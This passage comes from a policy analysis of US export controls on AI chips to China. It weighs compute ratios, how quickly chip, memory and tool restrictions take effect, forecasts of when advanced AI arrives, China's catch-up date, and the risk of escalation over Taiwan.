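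Limited capital is the main competing explanation for the compute gap. Chan attributes the shortage to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Private investment in AI last year was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a 23-fold difference, according to The Next Web (2026). This comparison overstates the gap because it excludes much of what the Chinese state and large companies spend.

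The formula can show how much depends on the missing comparison. Suppose the ratio is now 7, and consider what it might have been if China had been free to buy chips:

| Ratio without restrictions | Part of the lag due to the restrictions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 months |
| 3 | 5 months |
| 4.5 | 2.6 months |
| 7 | None |

The third row roughly matches the ratio of Microsoft's spending to Alibaba's, so it is a reasonable central case. But Alibaba might have planned to spend more if it could have bought Nvidia's best chips, so the restrictions may also have caused some of the spending gap. If methods are improving faster than assumed, every figure in the table is too high, by about 40% if *a* is 11 instead of 3.

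The restrictions probably also pushed Chinese labs into some of the efficiency work that now shortens the lag. Chan says the labs did this work largely out of necessity. The restrictions have therefore probably held back the best Chinese models less than the loss of compute alone would suggest. But the labs would presumably have made some of the same efficiency gains anyway, since cheaper models attract more customers.

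Mistral AI, a French developer, is a rough comparison for Chinese labs because it can buy any American chip it can afford. Its Medium 3.5 model, released in the same week of April 2026 as DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 142.5 on Epoch AI's index, at least 16 months behind the frontier. Access to chips is evidently not enough to keep a lab near the frontier. France is a poor proxy for an unrestricted China, which would have far more engineers and money, but the comparison weakens the assumption that any lag in Chinese models must come from export controls.

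A better test of the effect of compute may come in 2027. If the government enforces the remote-access rule, labs that relied on foreign data centres should fall behind those that train mainly in China. That gap would be much stronger evidence than any comparison between countries, provided the blocks on distillation affect both groups about equally.

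## Whether the delay lasts until it matters

If another round adds a few months to China's capability lag, the value of those months depends on when they fall. The timing argument involves three dates:

1. when the round starts to hold back Chinese models
2. when the capability that the United States wants to delay arrives
3. when China's own chip supply makes the restrictions irrelevant (the catch-up date)

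A round of restrictions can achieve its aim only if it takes effect before the capability arrives and China catches up after that. If China catches up sooner, the delay ends before it can be useful.

China's existing lag gives the United States a little more time for a round of restrictions to start working. If an American lab reaches the capability in January 2028 and a Chinese lab would normally follow in July, a round that starts to slow Chinese labs in April could still delay the Chinese lab past July.

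### How soon each kind of restriction takes effect

A ban on chip sales affects models only after a delay. A company needs roughly 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and then roughly 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. The first Chinese models to suffer from a ban would therefore come out 12 to 30 months after it. Users of existing models may notice sooner, because serving them requires chips but no new training.

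A rule that takes away chips already in use affects labs sooner than one that blocks new purchases, because those chips have already been bought and installed. If Chinese labs lose their rented chips in February 2027, their experiments stop at once, and the models they would have released over the following year and a half come out later or weaker.

Restrictions on memory take longer to work when buyers have a stockpile. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, and China's stock seems to have lasted about two years. If the effect takes another one or two years to reach models, the total lag is three to four years.

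Restrictions on tools take the longest to have an effect. China lost its first EUV machine in 2019, and by about 2023 it was clear that this was limiting SMIC's production. Adding the same one or two years gives a total delay of five or six years. A new round of tool restrictions would probably be about as slow, since Chinese memory makers already have enough DUV machines to expand until about 2029. Limits on servicing could take effect sooner if machines broke down and Chinese engineers couldn't repair them.

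| Restriction | Years until it affects models | If imposed in early 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Up to 1.5 | 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Chip sales | 1–2.5 | 2028 to mid-2029 |
| Memory, if China has a stockpile | 3–4 | 2030–2031 |
| Chipmaking tools | About 5 | About 2032 |

### When the capability might arrive

In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

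Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. METR thought AI itself was responsible for most of the increase. Extrapolating from this and similar data, Lifland and colleagues got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 with simple methods and February 2027 with their more detailed model.

Others have made similar forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

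Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He put the chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%.

They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed amount of compute. If it can, better AI finds more efficient methods, which produce better AI, and years of progress might happen in months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence for this is strong enough. The answer also affects the case for the restrictions. If progress still depends on adding compute, a country short of chips stays behind for longer. If a fixed amount is enough, a Chinese lab with a modest number of chips might start the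 same process once it knew how.

These forecasts also concern different capabilities. Automating AI research is a narrower achievement than automating all work, which explains some of the gap between 2027 and 2040.

Forecasts can change quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that companies would value above all their human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. Forecasts can also move later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A year later, according to Fortune (2026), he thought "powerful AI" might arrive within one to two years. A restriction on tools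 takes about five years to affect models, so a government that imposes one has to commit to it for much longer than these forecasts usually stay the same.

### When China could catch up

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. It considers two American policies. Under deal-making, Chinese companies could rent chips from the large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the United States would stop most renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

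| American policy | US–China ratio, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-making | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

China doesn't reach parity by 2030 in any of these scenarios. Huawei's projected output for that year supports this conclusion, even in Epoch AI's optimistic case.

The restrictions could become irrelevant well before parity, though, because the United States would have a lead even under free trade. They stop mattering once the ratio falls to what it would have been without them. Nobody knows that figure, but 2 to 4.5 is a plausible range. Under strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth, the ratio falls from 12 to 5 in three years, or by about a quarter each year. If it kept falling at that rate:

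| Ratio without restrictions | Catch-up date |
|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2030 or 2031 |
| 3 | About 2032 |
| 2 | About 2033 |
| 1 (parity) | 2035 or 2036 |

If Chinese production grows slowly, the ratio is still rising in 2030, so there is no catch-up date to calculate. The earliest plausible catch-up date is therefore around the early 2030s, and China might not catch up until the 2040s or later.

The date could move forward without much warning. CSIS argues that China will probably hide important advances until they are complete, so the United States may learn of them one or two years late. It adds that China might find a way around EUV machines, just as it became a leader in electric cars without first mastering petrol engines. Powerful AI could also make the forecasts wrong, because they assume that human engineers will solve the manufacturing problems.

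### Three cases for a round in early 2027

The table compares the three dates for a capability that arrives in 2028, 2032 or 2040. The last column uses the earlier estimate that each doubling of the compute ratio adds about four months to China's lag.

| Capability arrives | Restrictions that act in time | Has China caught up? | Extra delay from strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Rented chips; chip sales in part | No | Up to 4 months |
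| 2032 | Chips and memory; tools only just | Possibly | About 3 to 7 months |
| 2040 | All | Probably, unless its production grows slowly | Probably little or none |

Strict enforcement would double the ratio in 2027, from 6 to 12. That would eventually add about four months to the delay, but not all of it would show up in models by 2028. New restrictions on memory and tools would come too late to have an effect by then. Older restrictions would still matter because they limit how many chips Huawei can make in 2027.

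**2032.** A broad round works best in this case because nearly every kind of restriction has had time to take effect. If Chinese production grows slowly, strict enforcement raises the 2030 ratio from 5 under deal-making to 17, equivalent to about seven months. If production grows quickly, the ratio rises only from 3 to 5, or about three months. The speed at which Chinese production grows therefore matters roughly as much as the choice between the two American policies. Restrictions on tools are useful here even if they affect models only just in time, because they also postpone the catch-up date by slowing Chinese production.

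By 2040, a round of restrictions imposed in 2027 would no longer be delaying China. The United States could still impose new ones in the 2030s, but by then China might need little that the United States could withhold.

If Erdil's two milestones are treated as one, his estimates put about 20% of the probability before 2029, 30% between 2029 and 2040, and 50% after 2040. Kokotajlo puts more than half before 2029. Restrictions on tools are therefore a bet on the middle case, which neither forecaster considers the most likely.

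### Who relies on which timeline

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* makes the best-known case for restrictions if very powerful AI arrives soon. He expected it to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He argued that a country can hide a billion dollars' worth of chip purchases but would struggle to hide a hundred billion. If China can't get the chips, only the United States and its allies will have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

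Amodei's company competes with Chinese labs and would benefit from the restrictions he supports. His argument has also held up only in part. Chinese companies seem to have had about 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, much more than the "few tens of thousands" of chips he thought smugglers and exporters might get past the rules. But that total was spread over many owners and four channels, and it is not obviously enough for one lab to do what he described.

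CSIS argues that the restrictions will work mainly once a single model needs millions of chips, which fits the 2032 case better than the 2028 one. In the same analysis, CSIS warns against celebrating early, because nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive.

On a long timeline, the worry is that China will use the time to build its own industry, with the restrictions giving it more reason to do so. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from an American law and economics think tank, attributes this view to Ben Thompson, author of the newsletter Stratechery. It also cites the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought the restrictions would let China win in the long run unless AI achieved something important in the short run.

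Thompson's proposal depends less on AI timelines than on Taiwan. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* recommends letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and letting Huawei order from TSMC, while closing the gaps in the restrictions on chipmaking tools. China would then have good chips but would depend on Taiwan for them. The proposal gives up any delay before about 2032 to push back the catch-up date. It made more sense in February 2025 than it does now, because Beijing has since shown that it will turn away American chips to protect Huawei's market.

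Some critics think restrictions fail no matter when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, they argue, existing factories have already determined who will have the chips. If it takes longer, chips will end up wherever people can make the most money from them, just as Russian oil still sells despite sanctions, and the countries that use AI best will gain the most.

The first half of this argument holds for tools but not for chips, which can change hands within months. The second half overstates how much chips resemble oil. A company can buy oil from many countries, but only a few firms can make advanced chips, and a lab that wants a hundred thousand of them in one building can't easily assemble them from small illegal purchases. Even for oil, sanctions have forced Russia to sell at a discount. The argument also omits the years from about 2029 to 2035, when most restrictions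 would have taken effect and China might not yet have caught up.

### Whether there is one decisive date

The three-date test assumes that one capability matters more than all the others. The usual candidate is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help. According to Rhodium Group, the main policy disagreement is whether this would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects.

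Anthropic's *2028* (2026) falls between the two. It expects AI to help build better AI, so that a lead in compute grows into a lasting lead in AI, but says the competition has no finish line. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but argues that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

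If progress is gradual, the test applies separately to many capabilities, such as finding software flaws, designing weapons or running a factory. A round of restrictions that comes too late to affect one capability may still delay a later one. This weakens the objection that it is already too late to act, but it makes each delay less valuable, because no single delay decides who wins.

### What a lead of months is worth

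A delay of a few months can matter a great deal in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos Preview model, which can find software flaws on its own. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. If China had built such a model first, its hackers could have looked for the same flaws before anyone fixed them.

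Many other uses take longer. A company may need years to reorganise its work around AI, and an army has to buy equipment and train people. Anthropic argues that a government could start using some new military capabilities within weeks, but this is more plausible for software than for anything that requires new aircraft or ships.

The value of a month of delay also depends on how fast AI is improving. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, four extra months of lag equal about eight months of progress at the old rate. In the kind of explosion that Erdil considers unlikely, ten years of progress might take six months, so four months would equal almost seven years of ordinary progress. People who expect such an explosion therefore care about delays that others would dismiss.

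Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightened the restrictions and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models. The formula for the capability lag suggests how much compute this would take:

| Lead | Ratio needed if Chinese labs have no special advantage | Ratio needed if they get three times as much from their compute |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7.5 | 22 |
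| 24 months | 56 | 170 |

Chinese labs currently seem to have about a threefold advantage, partly from distillation. With that advantage, the ratio of 12 that Rhodium expects in 2027 under strict enforcement would give a lead of only about eight months, or about 15 months if the advantage disappeared. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore possible if almost everything goes well. The upper end would require a much larger compute gap than in any of Rhodium's scenarios. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, relayed CNBC's more cautious forecast that restrictions on chips and distillation could widen the gap through 2027.

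A government could also use the lead to slow down. If American labs are eight months ahead, they could in principle spend that long on safety before a Chinese lab caught up. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies believe the United States can slow its own labs only if China slows down too. Safety work may be the best use of a short lead, but it would require American companies to stop competing with each other for that long.

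Keeping the lead also requires American companies to keep their methods secret. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A theft could wipe out a lead built over several rounds of restrictions. They also think companies are not on track to make such a system safe, and they call for a pause followed by an international agreement. People who expect short timelines therefore don't necessarily favour a race, and may want the restrictions mainly to buy time.

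### Compute after China has the capability

The delay continues after a Chinese lab first matches an American model, because compute also limits how many copies of a model each country can run. According to Fortune, Amodei expects that by about 2027 a single cluster will be able to run millions of copies of an AI, each working faster than a person. If the United States could run a million copies and had 12 times as much compute as China, China could run about 83,000 with the same model and equally efficient software.

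China would also need longer to match the scale of US deployment than to match the model. If its compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the compute needed to run a model of given ability falls by two-thirds each year, China would need 15 months to run as many copies as the United States could at the start. Stealing the model wouldn't shorten this wait. ICLE quotes Dylan Patel as saying that a trained model does "effectively nothing" until someone has the compute to run it.

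The restrictions can therefore hold China to a smaller share of the world's AI work even after they stop delaying its best models. How much this matters depends on the task. A few thousand copies of a model may be enough to find flaws in a power grid's software, whereas automating a large part of an economy would take many millions.

### Whether China is running the same race

The timing argument also assumes that China wants the capability America is trying to delay. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that limits on China's AI industry and Beijing's policies have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress too. The economist Diana Choyleva (2026) argues in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain* that China can pursue frontier AI and also put AI to wide practical use, which may matter more to the rest of Asia than who has the smartest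 model.

If Beijing cares most about factories, public services and exports, an eight-month-old model may be good enough, and delaying China's access to frontier models achieves less. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. But wide use also requires a lot of compute, so the restrictions would still hurt China, mainly by making AI scarce or expensive rather than less capable.

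China's aims could also change. Its government may see AI as a useful industrial tool in 2026 but as a military necessity after an American breakthrough, and may then put its best chips into one national project. The restrictions would limit that project, since China can't quickly produce the chips it has gone without.

### The danger of a closing window

If the restrictions did seem likely to give the United States a decisive lead, China could have a reason to act before then. Stratechery applies this argument to Taiwan. China has had good reason to wait, because its economic and military position has improved each year. If it expects the United States to develop powerful military AI that China lacks, waiting becomes riskier and an early attack more attractive.

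ICLE adds that the restrictions reduce what China would lose in a war. Chinese companies that can't order advanced chips from TSMC would lose less if its factories were destroyed, and they have more reason to build their own. American companies still depend heavily on TSMC's factories, so a war could stop most of the growth in American compute and bring the catch-up date forward, even if China gained no chips from it.

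Supporters of the restrictions have two main replies. Anthropic argues that an overwhelming American lead in AI would deter aggression, and that a close race would also be dangerous because companies would test models less before releasing them and governments would hesitate to regulate. Amodei adds that equality in AI might not be stable, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and combine AI with its large industrial base to take the lead.

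These replies are more convincing about the period after the United States has secured its lead. The objection is that China might act before then, when it can't be deterred by a capability the United States doesn't yet have. Anthropic also expects a large lead to make China more willing to cooperate on safety. Dwarkesh Patel draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo, that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty.

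The danger depends on what Chinese leaders believe. If they see AI as a technology that spreads gradually, a lag of a few months gives them no reason to start a war. If they come to share the AI Futures Project's view, the same lag could look decisive. The risk is therefore greatest in the case where the restrictions would be most valuable.

Thompson's plan would reduce this risk by making China depend on Taiwan again, but it would give Chinese labs the best chips during the years when Amodei and Kokotajlo expect the decisive progress. A less drastic option would be to keep the restrictions but offer China a share of the benefits. Amodei writes that the aim is to prevent China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the advances in science and medicine that powerful AI may bring. The offer would work only if Chinese leaders believed it, and American policy on the H20 and H200 has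 given them little reason to.
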